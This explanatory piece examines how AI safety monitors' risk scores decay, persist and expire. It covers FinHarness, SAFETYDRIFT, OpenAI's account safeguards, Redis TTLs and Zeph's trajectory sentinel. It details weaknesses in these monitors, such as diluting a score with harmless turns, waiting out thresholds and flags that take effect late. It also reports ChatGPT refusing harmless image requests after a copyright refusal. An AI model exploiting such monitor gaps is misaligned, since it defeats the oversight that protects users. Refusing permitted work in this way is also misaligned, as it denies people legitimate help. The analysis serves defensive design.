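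Iklody, Wagener and colleagues (2018), in *Decaying Indicators of Compromise*, wanted to control both when a score reaches zero and how the decline is spread over that period. A steady drain falls at the same speed throughout. Exponential decay falls fastest at the start, and its single parameter determines both the shape and how long the score lasts. They proposed

score = base score × (1 − (t/τ)^(1/δ)),

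where t is the time since anyone last reported seeing the threat, τ is its lifetime and δ is the decay speed. At t = τ the score is exactly zero. If δ is 1, the score falls in a straight line. Below 1 it falls slowly at first and then quickly, and above 1 it does the reverse. The curve in the table at the start of this section has δ = 0.5.

Mokaddem, Wagener and colleagues (2019), in *Taxonomy driven indicator scoring in MISP threat intelligence platforms*, give example values for δ, but two of them don't fit the formula. They want the score of a malicious address with a lifetime of 168 hours to halve after 48 hours, and give δ = 0.55. With that value, the printed formula leaves about 90% of the score after 48 hours. Halving it requires a δ of about 1.8, or 1/0.55. The value for phishing links, 1.3, is inverted in the same way, while the one for file fingerprints fits the formula. Anyone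 using these values in a safety monitor should check the resulting curve first.

Estimating a lifetime is difficult even with plenty of data. Mokaddem and colleagues chose a lifetime of five days using data on about 584,000 phishing links with 93 million sightings. In a two-month simulation, their rule removed nearly 60% of links at the right time or later, and 40% too early.

Near the end of the lifetime, the score is also very sensitive to the lifetime's exact length. A study published by SANS, a security training organisation, adjusted the lifetime to the habits of particular hacking groups. For a web domain last seen 18 days earlier, the adjustment lowered the score from 64 to 3.25 out of 100. Both scores fit a curve with δ = 0.5 if the lifetime shrinks from 30 days to about 18.3.

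According to MISP's training slides, a new sighting resets the score to its base value. This suits deciding whether a threat is still active, since a second report mainly shows that the first hasn't gone out of date. But in a safety monitor, a user whose score went back to 3 after every flag could trigger any number of flags without exceeding 3. To accumulate risk, the monitor would instead have to apply the curve to each flag separately and add the results, which means storing every flag's time.

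### Turns or hours

Any of these rules can measure time in hours or in turns. FinHarness keeps 70% of its session score after each quiet turn, which gives a half-life of about 1.9 turns. The moving average in Session Risk Memory keeps 75%, which gives a half-life of about 2.4 turns. *DreamGuard* (2026), a monitor for AI agents, measures time in steps. It uses a moving average to catch weak evidence that persists and a plain average over the most recent steps to keep older evidence from dominating.

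If the score decays per turn, a user who leaves for a week returns to the same score, but a busy user can clear it in minutes. With a factor of 0.7, ten harmless messages reduce the score by 97%, and someone can easily send ten messages in five minutes. If the score decays with clock time, those ten messages make almost no difference, and the week away clears it. The difference between the two methods is greater for agents, which may take hundreds of steps in an hour and then wait overnight for a person to approve something.

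Fading the score by turns instead of clock time helps honest heavy users. If one message in a thousand is falsely flagged and the score fades per message, someone who sends 50 messages a day has the same average score as someone who sends 5. Under clock time, the heavier user's average is ten times higher, although a short half-life can keep both averages low. The drawback of counting in turns is dilution, since every harmless message helps remove the effect of a harmful one.

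Measuring decay in turns probably works best for a single conversation. If a user has been steering a model towards something harmful, an hour's break is no evidence that they have stopped. For a record that covers months, clock time makes more sense, because old information goes out of date even if nothing new arrives.

*Reputation as Community Memory for the Agentic Web* (Chard, Ellerm and colleagues, 2026) describes Cairn, a service on which AI agents rate websites, tools and one another. Cairn halves the weight of each rating every three days, so that a good or bad reputation fades unless others keep confirming it. The older reputation system it builds on instead reduces a rating's weight each time a new one arrives.

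The score Cairn reports fades faster than its half-life suggests. It starts at a neutral 0.5, and one very bad rating lowers it to 0.458. Three days later the evidence has halved, but the score has risen to 0.486, about two-thirds of the way back to neutral, because Cairn also gives less weight to an average based on little evidence. A monitor that converts its stored points into another number before comparing it with the threshold would need a similar check.

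A monitor could also calculate the decay both by message count and by elapsed time, then apply whichever has removed less of the score. Neither a quick burst of harmless messages nor a week of silence would then clear it. But honest users would also wait longer for their scores to fall, and someone who rarely used the service could keep a raised score from a single afternoon for months.

### FinHarness: decay that can stop

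The decay rate can change. Villamizar and colleagues recommend slower decay while a route is down, so that its score doesn't recover during the failure that raised it. *FinHarness*, the monitor for financial agents, can switch decay off for the rest of a session.

After each user message, fixed rules produce a signal between 0 and 1, and the session score becomes

new score = the larger of the new signal and γ × old score.

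The factor γ is normally 0.7. It permanently becomes 1.0 once the user refers back to something the conversation doesn't support, claims that the agent is in a test or debugging mode, or cites an approval code that doesn't exist. FinHarness treats these as structural signals. Pressure or false urgency, which the paper calls coercion, produces an equally strong signal but doesn't change γ.

| Quiet turns since the signal | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
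|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coercion | 0.85 | 0.595 | 0.417 | 0.292 | 0.204 |
| False reference | 0.85 | 0.85 | 0.85 | 0.85 | 0.85 |

When the score is 0.5 or more, the monitor tells the agent that the request looks unsafe. From 0.25 up to 0.5 it labels the request uncertain, and between 0.1 and 0.25 it adds no label. The coercion signal therefore still produces an unsafe label after one quiet turn, an uncertain label after two or three, and no label after four. After a false reference, the unsafe label lasts until the session ends. The labels are only advice, and the agent may decide to continue.

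Switching off decay freezes the whole score, including parts that would otherwise have faded. If coercion raises the score to 0.85 and the user cites a false approval code in the next message, the score stays at 0.85 from then on, even though the code's own signal is only 0.70. An honest customer who misremembers an earlier message could get stuck with a high score in the same way. The paper doesn't report how often that happens. Before the agent had used any tools, the rules as a whole raised warnings in 53 of 107 attacks and 3 of 107 legitimate cases.

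Because the formula takes the larger value instead of a sum, repeated weak signals don't build up in the session score. FinHarness adds them up in a separate window covering the agent's last five proposed actions. Each action's risk is the larger of the session score and the action's own score. If the five risks add up to more than 1.0, a stronger model, GPT-4o, checks the action instead of the cheaper GPT-4o-mini. Four actions at 0.22 add up to 0.88 and a fifth brings the total to 1.1, so the stronger model checks the fifth. If the session score is frozen at 0.85, the stronger model checks every action from the second onwards.

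The paper claims that attackers cannot succeed by waiting for the score to fall after a structural signal. It is true that waiting won't lower the score, but the agent can still ignore the advice, and the tests didn't include attackers who knew the rules.

On a benchmark of 107 attacks and 107 legitimate cases, FinHarness reduced the share of successful attacks from 38.3% to 15.0%, or 25 fewer attacks. The share of legitimate cases the agent approved fell from 41.1% to 39.3%, or two fewer cases.

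These figures are for the whole system, and the paper has no test in which only the decay rule changes. A simpler set-up, in which GPT-4o checked every action and saw the last five steps, reduced successful attacks to 17.8%. FinHarness's result differed from that by three attacks, which could easily be chance. When FinHarness also used GPT-4o for every action, successful attacks fell to 8.4%, which is better evidence that its other parts help. But those parts include the decaying score, the rules for messages and actions, the recall of earlier steps and the warnings to the agent.

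Escalating to a stronger model can also backfire. On a larger set of 856 attacks, 20.1% succeeded against FinHarness, compared with 22.1% when GPT-4o checked every action. But among 24 attacks that gave the agent a direct malicious instruction, 6 succeeded against FinHarness, compared with 2 when GPT-4o-mini alone checked every action. In one of the 6, the accumulated risk correctly triggered escalation, but the stronger model approved changes to an audit record because the attacker had described them as a routine correction.

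The decay rule probably had little effect in these tests, because it acts between user messages and the cases on the main benchmark were short. Legitimate cases averaged about four checked actions, and attacks averaged between two and three. The researchers set the factor of 0.7 by hand so that an isolated weak signal of 0.30 would drop to 0.21 after one quiet turn and lose its label. Their results can't show whether 0.5 or 0.9 would have worked better.

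## How an elevated state begins, what it changes and how it ends

The simplest monitor acts on a risk score using one threshold, which separates a normal state from an elevated one. Others, such as FinHarness and THRD, have several levels, so a slightly raised score changes treatment only slightly.

Using several levels of restriction reduces the harm from a badly placed threshold if each step up is small. With a single threshold at 3 points, a user at 2.9 gets ordinary treatment and a user at 3.0 gets the full restriction, even though their scores may differ by only a couple of hours of decay.

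Whole numbers make poor thresholds when the score decays. Suppose each flag adds 1 point, the half-life is 24 hours and a user raises three flags over an hour. The earlier flags have decayed slightly when the last one arrives, so the total is 2.96 and would not reach a threshold of 3 without a fourth flag. A monitor that should react to three flags in quick succession needs a threshold of perhaps 2.5.

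### Two thresholds instead of one

A score that hovers around a threshold switches the elevated state on and off. For example, if the user with two false flags a day receives them exactly 12 hours apart, her score eventually rises to 3.41 with each flag and falls to 2.41 before the next. The table shows her state once this pattern has settled.

| Hours since the last flag | Score | One threshold at 3 | Enter at 3, leave at 2 |
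|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.41 | Elevated | Elevated |
| 4 | 3.04 | Elevated | Elevated |
| 8 | 2.71 | Normal | Elevated |
| Just under 12 | 2.41 | Normal | Elevated |
| 12, with a new flag | 3.41 | Elevated | Elevated |

With one threshold, she enters the elevated state twice a day and leaves it about four and a half hours later each time. The same question might get a guarded answer at nine in the morning and a full one at three in the afternoon. If each entry alerts a reviewer, the reviewer gets two alerts a day about a situation that hasn't changed.

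The usual remedy is hysteresis, which means setting a lower threshold for leaving a state than for entering it. Thermostats do this so that the heating doesn't switch on and off every minute. In the last column of the table, the user enters the elevated state at 3 and leaves only when her score drops below 2. Her score doesn't drop that low while the flags keep coming. If they stop, she leaves about 18 hours after the last one. Villamizar and colleagues gave internet routers two thresholds for the same reason. A router stops using an unstable route at the higher threshold and starts using it again at the lower one.

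Hysteresis makes the state steadier but not more accurate. This user's flags are all false, and she is now restricted 24 hours a day instead of nine. The gap between the thresholds should therefore be no wider than needed to prevent flicker.

The monitor also has to store the state alongside the score and its timestamp, because it can't work out the state from the score alone. A score of 2.5 can now mean either state, depending on whether it rose from 1.5 or fell from 3.5.

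### Minimum and maximum duration

An elevated state can be short if a burst of flags only just reaches the threshold. With a single threshold of 2.5, three flags within an hour produce an elevated state that lasts less than six hours, so one that begins in the evening ends before a reviewer arrives at work. A minimum duration of a day would prevent that. An exit threshold of 1.5 has nearly the same effect here, because the score takes about 24 hours to fall that far.

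Long bursts create the opposite problem. An agent stuck in a loop can attempt the same forbidden action dozens of times in a few minutes. If that adds 96 points, a score with a 24-hour half-life takes six days to fall to 1.5, and a score that drains by 1.5 points a day takes 63. A monitor can prevent this by capping the score. With a cap of 6 points, the state ends two days after the last flag under the half-life and three days after it under the drain. The capped score is the same after 6 flags as after 96, so the log should still record the full count.

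A maximum duration can also run from the moment the elevated state began, regardless of later flags. That gives an honest user a firm end date, but it would also end the state for someone who was still triggering flags. It makes more sense to measure the maximum from the latest flag, or to require a human decision before the state continues past a fixed date.

The elevated state can also prolong itself. If it triggers a stricter checker, that checker will probably raise more false flags, and people who get a refusal often rephrase the request and try again. With a 24-hour half-life, a user who normally raises one false flag every two days has an average score of 0.72. If the stricter checker triples that rate, the average rises to 2.2, which is above an exit threshold of 1.5. To avoid this, the score used to end the state can exclude flags that only the stricter checker would have raised.

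A user who can't send messages during a pause produces no turns. If the score faded only with turns, it would never fall and the pause would never end, so pauses need to end based on elapsed time.

### Responses from mild to severe

A monitor can respond to an elevated state in many ways. Roughly in order of how much they cost the user, they include:

- Logging. The monitor records the state for later review and treats the user as before.
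- More careful answers. The model still helps but leaves out details that someone could misuse.
- A stronger checker. OpenAI can hold back a reply to a user of its developer service until extra checks finish. If the reply fails them, the user sees none of it.
- A less capable model. The company sends the user's requests to a model that could do less damage.
- Human approval. An agent has to wait for a person to approve some or all of its actions.
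- A pause. The user or agent loses access for a time.

The milder responses suit weak evidence because they do little harm when they are mistaken. An honest user may never notice an extra check that takes two seconds, so a monitor could run it for everyone with a score above 1. A mistaken pause can make someone lose a day's work.

Human approval is relatively easy on the user but takes a lot of the approver's time, so it works best for a few consequential actions. For agents that do security work, OpenAI's *Cybersecurity checks* advises developers to deny unauthorised actions, hold ambiguous or high-risk ones for a person, and keep blocking when no review is available. An approval step that lets everything through when no reviewer is available offers little protection. But stopping an agent halfway through a task can also do harm, for example if it has deleted the old copy of a database and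 not yet written the new one.

### States with no exit

Some monitors use states that an agent can never leave. *SAFETYDRIFT* (Dhodapkar and Pishori, 2026) describes a monitor that tracks the most sensitive data an agent has read, the most powerful kind of tool it has used, and whether anyone can undo its actions. Twelve rules assign each combination to one of five levels: safe, mild, elevated, critical or violated. Reading a file of passwords is enough to raise the level to "elevated". If the agent then sends something over the network that nobody can take back, the level becomes "violated".

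The measures for data and tools can rise but never fall, since an agent that has read a password can't unread it. "Violated" is an absorbing state, the mathematical term for a state that a process never leaves once it has entered. In the 2,375 steps from which Dhodapkar and Pishori estimated their model, no agent ever moved down a level. (Their formula would permit it in some cases, because it takes reversibility from the latest action alone, while the text describes reversibility as cumulative.)

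The monitor uses past runs to estimate how likely an agent at a given level is to reach "violated" within the next few steps. If the probability is too high, the monitor blocks the action, warns the agent, suggests a safer alternative or asks a person. The model is a Markov chain, so the probability of the next level depends only on the current one. An agent at "safe" had a 54% chance of staying there at the next step, a 32% chance of moving to "mild" and a 14% chance of moving to "elevated".

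The paper concludes that every agent will eventually violate safety if nobody supervises it. This follows from the model's design and would hold even for very careful agents. If the level can't fall, and every level below the top has some chance of leading higher, a long enough run always ends at the top. A score that never decayed caused the same problem for the honest heavy user. Dhodapkar and Pishori point out that real agents finish their tasks and stop, so the probability of a violation over the next few steps is more useful.

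Those probabilities show that a higher level isn't always more dangerous. Across all tasks, agents at "mild" had a 46% chance of reaching "violated" within five steps, compared with 30% for agents at "critical". This is because the figures combine different kinds of work, and agents at "mild" were often doing research and communication tasks, where every run ended in a violation. Within those tasks, the chance was 85% from "mild" and 97% from "elevated". In system administration and code debugging, it stayed below 5% from every level. A monitor that applied one threshold to all agents would therefore needlessly restrict many agents doing system administration.

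The monitor caught 36 of 38 violations in the test runs and wrongly flagged 4 of 34 safe runs. A language model that judged each step separately caught 53% of violations and wrongly flagged 38% of safe runs. A much simpler rule would have matched the monitor's results. Over the whole data set, all 100 communication runs and 80 of the 100 data-handling runs ended in a violation, compared with 6 of the other 157. Flagging every communication and data-handling run, regardless of what the agent did, would have caught 97% of violations and wrongly flagged 12% of safe runs. The test therefore can't show how much the levels add to knowing the type of task.

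The labels may also exaggerate the number of violations. The software that assigned them could detect that an agent had sent an email after reading sensitive data, but it couldn't read the email. As Dhodapkar and Pishori acknowledge, it counted an agent as a violator even if the agent had removed the sensitive parts.

An absorbing state makes sense for facts that time doesn't change, such as that an email was sent or data was leaked. But a suspicion concerns what someone may be about to do, and evidence about that becomes less informative with age. THRD's permanent refusal and Session Risk Memory's lasting flag both treat a suspicion as an established fact, though only within one session.

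Even a fact that raised an agent's risk level can stop being relevant. A leaked password is useless once an administrator changes it, and an agent that starts a new session without the sensitive file in its context can no longer copy from that file. A monitor with one-way levels should let an authorised person record such changes, or long-running agents will accumulate restrictions that no longer protect anything.

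### A refusal that spread to coffee cups

*The Violation State* (DeVilling, 2026) describes what looks like a state that ChatGPT enters but doesn't leave. On 14 November 2025, DeVilling ran 40 conversations by hand in ChatGPT's web interface, which listed the model as GPT-5.1. Thirty of them began with a watermarked photo from a property listing and a request to remove the white text. ChatGPT refused. DeVilling then asked for a clean recreation of the room that didn't copy the photo, which ChatGPT had sometimes suggested itself, and ChatGPT refused that too.

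DeVilling then asked for four harmless images in a fixed order: a modern kitchen, a cozy bedroom, an abstract pattern in blue and gold, and a coffee cup on a wooden table. Each conversation ended with a request for a short program to calculate mortgage payments. Ten control conversations contained only these five requests.

| Request | Refused after the watermark request | Refused in controls |
|---|---|---|
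| Kitchen | 29 of 30 | 0 of 10 |
| Bedroom | 29 of 30 | 0 of 10 |
| Abstract pattern | 28 of 30 | 0 of 10 |
| Coffee cup | 30 of 30 | 0 of 10 |
| All images | 116 of 120 | 0 of 40 |

ChatGPT wrote the program every time, so the effect was limited to images. The paper's statistical test treats the 120 requests as independent, but they aren't, because they came from 30 conversations. The result is just as clear when counted by conversation. ChatGPT refused at least three of the four images in all 30 conversations that began with the watermark request, and none in the 10 controls.

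The cause of the refusals is less clear. The control conversations had no uploaded photo, so the comparison can't separate the effect of the refused requests from the effect of the copyrighted photo. A better control would have included the same photo with a request that ChatGPT accepts, such as describing the room.

DeVilling suggests two explanations. ChatGPT may set a hidden flag after a copyright refusal and then block all images for the rest of the conversation. Or the filter for image requests may read the whole conversation, including the photo and the refusals, and wrongly treat the new request as a continuation of the old one. In the second case, there is no stored state for a decay rule to act on. In 13 of the 30 conversations, ChatGPT's replies attributed the block to the earlier requests, but a language model's explanation of why a filter blocked something is weak evidence about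 the filter.

The refusals didn't become less common with time. DeVilling reports that ChatGPT refused 39 of 40 requests in the first two minutes, 51 of 52 between two and five minutes, and 27 of 28 after that. The longest conversation lasted 9.3 minutes. Temporary limits on the number of images interrupted 16 of the conversations, and the refusals resumed once the limits cleared. DeVilling concludes that ChatGPT was using an on-off flag for the session rather than a score that gradually faded.

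Nine minutes is too short a period to support that conclusion. A score with a 24-hour half-life would lose less than half a per cent in that time. Even if the score faded much faster, the refusals would continue until it fell below the exit threshold, and each refused image request might have raised it again. A proper test would leave the conversation untouched for an hour or a day before the next request.

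The timing figures are also unreliable. They add up to 117 refusals, but the main result has 116. DeVilling writes that nobody recorded times systematically in the first 20 conversations, yet the timing analysis covers all 120 requests. One of the four images ChatGPT produced supposedly came 8 to 12 minutes after the watermark request, which may be later than the longest time reported for any conversation.

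Only starting a new conversation cleared the refusals, but DeVilling tried little else apart from waiting a few minutes, and didn't test whether ChatGPT would make images again if the user asked it to disregard the photo. Each new conversation started afresh, and DeVilling saw no warnings or added scrutiny on the account after 30 such sessions in a day. This is some evidence that ChatGPT didn't add up copyright refusals across conversations at the time, or at least didn't act on them quickly. It is little evidence about how ChatGPT handled more serious misuse.

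The study has one author, who ran every conversation and classified every answer, and it covers one interface on one day. It measures only behaviour, and OpenAI may have changed the system since. Still, it shows how a badly designed state would look to an honest user. ChatGPT told people that a picture of a coffee cup violated its content policies, when the practical solution was to open a new chat. If the cause was a stored state, it affected far too many requests, and the user had no reliable way to learn that it existed.

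### Temporary states at OpenAI

OpenAI's newer safeguards for violence are narrower. According to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Says It Made Over 200 Law Enforcement Referrals in Q3 2026* (2026), the company announced on 30 October 2026 that ChatGPT would respond more conservatively when a user's recent chats show warning signs of possible violence. The change applies to information someone could misuse, so a user in this state should still get ordinary help with a recipe or a tax form. This is milder than ending a chat or pausing the account, two measures OpenAI announced at the same time.

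The announcement leaves out most of what users would need to predict how they will be treated. It doesn't define a warning sign or give the number of ended chats that leads to a pause. OpenAI writes that it is still working on how to recognise warning signs reliably. It also wants to apply the stricter limits to anyone it predicts is under 18, even if their chats show no sign of violent intent. For those users the limits wouldn't fade after a quiet period, because they would depend on age and not on a score.

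The safety summaries that OpenAI introduced in May 2026 work similarly across chats, but use a written note instead of a score. ChatGPT uses a summary only when it is relevant to a serious safety concern, so the treatment depends on both the person's history and the current request, which should prevent the coffee-cup problem. In OpenAI's own tests with GPT-5.5 Instant, the updates improved safe responses across several conversations by 52% in cases of harm to others and by 39% in cases of suicide and self-harm. Users showed no meaningful preference between ordinary answers written with and without the summaries.

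A description can also be wrong in ways that a number can't. In OpenAI's evaluations, the summaries scored 4.93 out of 5 for relevance to safety but 4.34 for factual accuracy. An inaccurate note could affect answers in several later chats, which is a good reason to let notes expire.

OpenAI's safeguards for cybersecurity and biology are broader. OpenAI says that extra automated checks for GPT-5.6 can begin after an account makes many recent requests that its systems consider risky. The checks may run on every request from the account to the two more capable versions of the model, including requests unrelated to either field. They can delay or block a reply, but the user can retry with a faster, less capable version that doesn't use them. OpenAI's notice about the checks doesn't mean that the company has found a violation. The user can report a mistake with the thumbs-down button, but this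 doesn't clear the state.

An account can leave this state only when its recent activity no longer meets the criteria and a temporary period has ended. New risky activity can extend the period. This amounts to a score-based exit with a minimum duration. OpenAI writes that there is "no single duration" for all accounts, as one would expect from any rule that responds to new flags. It could still publish the shortest possible period, or how long the state lasts after the final flag.

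OpenAI has also moved users of its coding tool Codex to a less capable model. OpenAI's *Cyber Safety*, written when GPT-5.3-Codex was new, explains that automated monitors sent suspicious traffic to the older GPT-5.2. Affected accounts could regain the newer model by joining Trusted Access, a programme in which users verify their identity. The page gives no date for access to return without that step. OpenAI recognised that the programme wouldn't suit everyone and planned to replace most account-level checks with checks on single requests. It hasn't dropped the approach entirely, since the help page for the programme's successor, Daybreak, still lists messages about temporary limits and OpenAI's use of fallback models.

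Checking each request separately would spare honest security researchers a lasting restriction, but the monitor could no longer take earlier requests into account. OpenAI's later account-level checks for GPT-5.6 suggest that it wanted to keep that ability, at least for its more capable models.

Only one of these states has a published length. When suspicious cybersecurity activity passes certain thresholds, OpenAI may temporarily revoke a developer's access to its most capable cybersecurity models. Developers who want access back "before the 7-day period ends" can contact support. If the developer hasn't given each end user an identifier, one person's activity may cause the whole organisation to lose access. Identifiers let OpenAI restrict only that person, after human review and warnings.

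| Measure | Published duration |
|---|---|
| More conservative answers after signs of violence | None; depends on "recent" chats |
| Account pause after several ended chats | None; "temporarily" |
| Safety summaries | None; "a limited time" |
| Extra checks for cybersecurity and biology | None; new risky activity extends the period |
| Codex requests sent to an older model | None; joining Trusted Access restores the newer model |
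| Loss of access to cybersecurity models in the developer service | 7 days |

The seven days in the last row are separate from the week that OpenAI usually gives organisations to stop sending high-risk requests after a warning.

Microsoft's Purview, which companies use to detect data leaks by their own staff, also resets an employee's risk level after a fixed number of days.

A company may have a reason to keep these periods secret, because an attacker could use a published duration to decide how long to wait. But anyone who receives a notice can estimate how long the restriction lasts by trying again each day. This is easy for an attacker with several accounts, but an honest user who needs the service for work on Monday can only guess. Publishing a maximum, such as "no longer than seven days after the last warning sign", would help that user plan without revealing the threshold or the weight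 of any flag.

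## How expired risk is removed: calculation on reading and expiry sweeps

A seven-day restriction ends on time only if software detects that the seven days are over. A monitor can calculate a record's current value each time it reads the record, or an expiry sweep can update it. The two methods work well together, as long as no decision depends on the sweep.

### Why a late sweep need not matter

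Suppose a monitor stores a weight and a time for each flag. The first function below calculates the score when it is read, and the second performs the expiry sweep.

```
score(user, now):
    total = 0
    for each stored flag of this user:
        age = now − flag.time
        if age < TTL:
            total = total + flag.weight × 2^(−age / half_life)
    return total

sweep(now):
    for each stored flag of every user:
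        if now − flag.time ≥ TTL:
            delete the flag
```

The sweep deletes only flags whose age has reached the TTL, and the first function already counts those as zero. The total is therefore the same whether the sweep has deleted all of them, some or none. If the job crashes on Friday evening and nobody restarts it until Monday, the database grows a little, but the crash doesn't change how any user is treated.

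Without the line that compares the age with the TTL, flags would keep counting until the sweep deleted them. For example, with a 48-hour window, no half-life, and a threshold of 2, a user with 1-point flags at hours 0 and 40 should leave the elevated state at hour 48. If the sweep didn't run until hour 60, she would stay restricted for 12 extra hours.

A job that decays the scores itself is even riskier. If it halves all stored scores at midnight, one missed run leaves them twice as high as they should be, and an accidental second run halves them again.

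With hysteresis, the monitor should decay the old score first, then update the state, then add the new flag. Suppose a user enters the elevated state at a score of 3 and leaves it below 2, and her score falls from 3.4 to 1.9 while she is away. Her next message raises a 1-point flag. If the monitor adds the flag before checking the state, the score is 2.9 and she stays restricted, although the state should have ended before she wrote. One check is enough after a gap of any length, since the score can only fall between flags.

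### What sweeps are still for

Calculation on reading doesn't remove records that nobody reads. If someone tries a chatbot once, triggers a false flag and never returns, their record stays in the database forever. An expiry sweep deletes such records and frees the memory they use. It also lets the company delete personal data by the date it promised, which matters even when the data no longer affects any decision.

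Sweeps can also lift restrictions that another system has copied. For example, a login server might store an account's paused status so that it doesn't have to query the monitor every time. When the pause expires, the monitor would return the correct status, but the login server never queries it and keeps the user out.

A sweep can send a message when it finds an expired restriction. *Time To Live*, from the documentation of the Spring programming framework, describes such messages for the Redis database. They go to every connected application that uses Spring's storage layer for Redis. The original record is gone by then, so Spring keeps a second copy for five more minutes to let the message include the old contents. Because messages can arrive late or get lost, it is safer to copy the end time to the login server along with the restriction, so that the server can check whether the restriction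 has expired.

### How Redis combines the two

Redis keeps its data in memory and lets a program give any record TTL. Redis' *EXPIRE*, a page of its documentation, describes how expired records disappear:

1. Redis stores the moment of expiry as an absolute time, not as a countdown. Time therefore keeps passing for a record while the server is off.
2. When a program asks for a record, Redis compares the expiry time with the clock. If the record has expired, Redis deletes it and the program gets nothing back.
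3. At regular intervals, Redis also tests a few randomly chosen records that have a TTL and deletes the expired ones. This removes records that no program will ever ask for again.
4. Copies of the database on other servers don't expire records independently. They wait for the main server to send a delete command, so that the copies stay consistent. If a copy has to take over as the main server, it already has all the expiry times.

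The sampling in step 3 saves computation but leaves some expired records behind. According to Redis (2024), versions before Redis 6 stopped sampling once fewer than 25% of the tested records had expired, so up to a quarter of the records could be expired and still take up memory. Redis 6 reduced this by keeping track of sampled records that were about to expire and starting the next round with them. A monitor that relies on Redis to delete personal data by a fixed date should still check that the data is gone, because random sampling doesn't guarantee when Redis will reach a given record.

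Before version 8, a Redis search could also skip the expiry check and return entries for records that had already expired. Redis now filters these out. A safety monitor might have the same problem if a reviewer's dashboard counted restricted accounts directly from the stored table without checking expiry. The count would include people whose restrictions had already ended.

Storing expiry as an absolute time also makes security depend on the computer's clock. In an example from the Redis documentation, a record with 1,000 seconds to live expires immediately if the clock is set 2,000 seconds ahead. A similar error on a monitor's server would end every short restriction at once.

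### When the TTL starts and what renews it

Many monitors will keep one record per user with a single TTL, which is simpler than a separate TTL for each flag. The designer then has to choose whether the TTL runs from the first flag or restarts with later events. Suppose the TTL is seven days, each flag adds 1 point, and a user who writes every day raises flags on days 0, 5 and 11.

| Rule | Score just after the flag on day 11 | Record ends |
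|---|---|---|
| Each flag has its own TTL | 2 | Day 18 |
| One TTL, fixed at the first flag | 1 | Day 7, then a new record ends on day 18 |
| One TTL, renewed by each flag | 3 | Day 18 |
| One TTL, renewed by every message | 3 | Never, while the user stays active |

A TTL fixed at the first flag gives the user a firm end date, but how long later flags count is arbitrary. The flag from day 5 counts for two days and the one from day 11 for seven. Renewing the TTL with each flag keeps a connected series together, but the honest heavy user's score can climb for months because each new flag extends the shared timer.

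Resetting a risk record's expiry time with every message is a mistake. It makes a temporary state permanent for anyone who uses the service at least once a week, and the only way to clear a false flag is to stay away. A developer could easily make this mistake by copying a common pattern. The Redis documentation shows how to record a website visit by adding each page view to a list and resetting the list's TTL to 60 seconds. This works well for a visit, which should last as long as the person keeps clicking, but an elevated-risk state should expire even if the person keeps using the service.

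A monitor can read a risk record without renewing it. According to JetBrains' *Expiring Keys*, the ordinary Redis read command doesn't change a record's TTL, while another command can read a record and set a new TTL at the same time. The second command is useful for keeping popular data in memory, but a monitor that used it for risk records would renew them with every check.

Whether a record expires also depends on the command used to write it. In Redis, adding 1 to a counter preserves its TTL, but replacing the stored value removes the TTL. A monitor that reads a score, applies the decay and writes back the result could therefore make the record permanent by accident. If the score decays on reading, the only harm is that the data is kept too long, but a mark meaning "restricted" would become a permanent label on the user.

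Redis can also set a TTL only if the record has none, which gives the fixed rule, or only if the new TTL would end later than the current one. The second option is useful for a monitor because a minor flag with a one-day TTL can't shorten a seven-day restriction. But it has no effect on a record without a TTL, which Redis treats as lasting forever, so a counter created by the first flag would never get an expiry date. The monitor therefore has to give the counter an initial TTL and use the "only if longer" option afterwards.

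### A flag that arrives during the sweep

A sweep can delete evidence that is only a moment old. Suppose it reads a user's record and finds that the TTL has passed. Before it deletes the record, the user triggers a new flag, and the monitor adds a point and sets a new TTL. The sweep then deletes the record based on the old TTL, and the new flag is lost.

If the sweep handles records one at a time, this gap lasts a fraction of a second. But a job that first lists a million expired records and then works through the list may reach some of them minutes later. The remedy is to check the expiry date again as part of the deletion:

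```
delete the record of this user
    only if record.expires_at ≤ now
```

The database has to check and delete in one indivisible step, because otherwise the same gap remains between the two operations. Storing each flag separately also avoids the problem, since the sweep then deletes only the old flag.

Adding a flag needs the same protection. If the monitor increments a new counter and crashes before setting its TTL, the counter will never expire. The website example in the Redis documentation puts both commands in one transaction, so Redis runs them together.

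### The Zeph trajectory sentinel

Zeph (2026) is an open-source AI agent with a monitor called the trajectory sentinel, which works out its score on reading. The sentinel keeps a list of flags, each with the number of the turn in which it was recorded. The weights in Zeph's code are:

| Flag | Points |
|---|---|
| High-confidence sign of prompt injection in a tool's output | 2.5 |
| Link or image removed because it might leak data; risky sequence of two tools | 2.0 |
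| Tool call that breaks a policy or falls outside the agent's task; unusually many tool calls or files read | 1.5 |
| Medium-confidence sign of prompt injection | 1.0 |
| Personal data removed from a tool's output | 0.5 |
| Low-confidence sign of prompt injection; failed tool call | 0.3 |

The sentinel calculates the score by multiplying each flag's weight by 0.85 for every turn since the flag and adding up the results, which gives a half-life of about 4.3 turns. By default, Zeph also removes flags once they are eight turns old. A score below 2 is "calm". From 2 it is "elevated", which only adds a note to the log. From 4 it is "high", which also sends an alert within the program. From 8 it is "critical", and a gate refuses every tool call. The program hides the score from the language model, so a model that is following planted instructions can't check how close it is to the limit.

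These details come from versions 0.21.2 and 0.21.4 of the project's components. The documentation for Zeph's newest release still lists the sentinel's module.

One of the project's tests raises a high-confidence injection flag in six turns in a row. The latest flag counts in full and each earlier one counts for 15% less than the next, so the score is

2.5 × (1 + 0.85 + 0.85² + 0.85³ + 0.85⁴ + 0.85⁵) = 2.5 × 4.15 ≈ 10.4.

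If no more flags follow, the score falls like this:

| Quiet turns | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Score | 10.38 | 8.82 | 7.50 | 5.69 | 4.16 | 2.85 | 1.74 | 0.80 | 0 |
| Level | Critical | Critical | High | High | High | Elevated | Calm | Calm | Calm |

The agent gets its tools back after two quiet turns and is calm after six. Decay alone would take 11 turns, but the window also starts removing flags on the third quiet turn.

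The window is the one part of the score that depends on a sweep. The scoring function doesn't check whether a flag is too old, and only the function that begins a new turn removes old flags. This is safe for now because that function also advances the turn counter, so flags can't age without the removal running. If a developer moved the removal to a background job, an eight-turn-old flag would still count for 27% of its weight until the job ran.

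New flags can also take effect late. When the gate refuses a call that breaks a policy, the flag waits in a queue until the next turn begins, so it can't affect other calls in the same turn. Zeph allows up to ten rounds of tool calls per turn by default, so an agent may be able to make more calls before the score includes the flag.

Honest work can also produce a high score. A tool call counts as failed if the command returns an error code, as test programs usually do when a test fails. A coding agent that runs six failing commands per turn gains 1.8 points each turn, and after seven such turns its score is 8.15. The gate would then block all the agent's tools, even though the agent was only having trouble fixing a bug. This would happen sooner if the separate flag for frequent tool calls were also raised.

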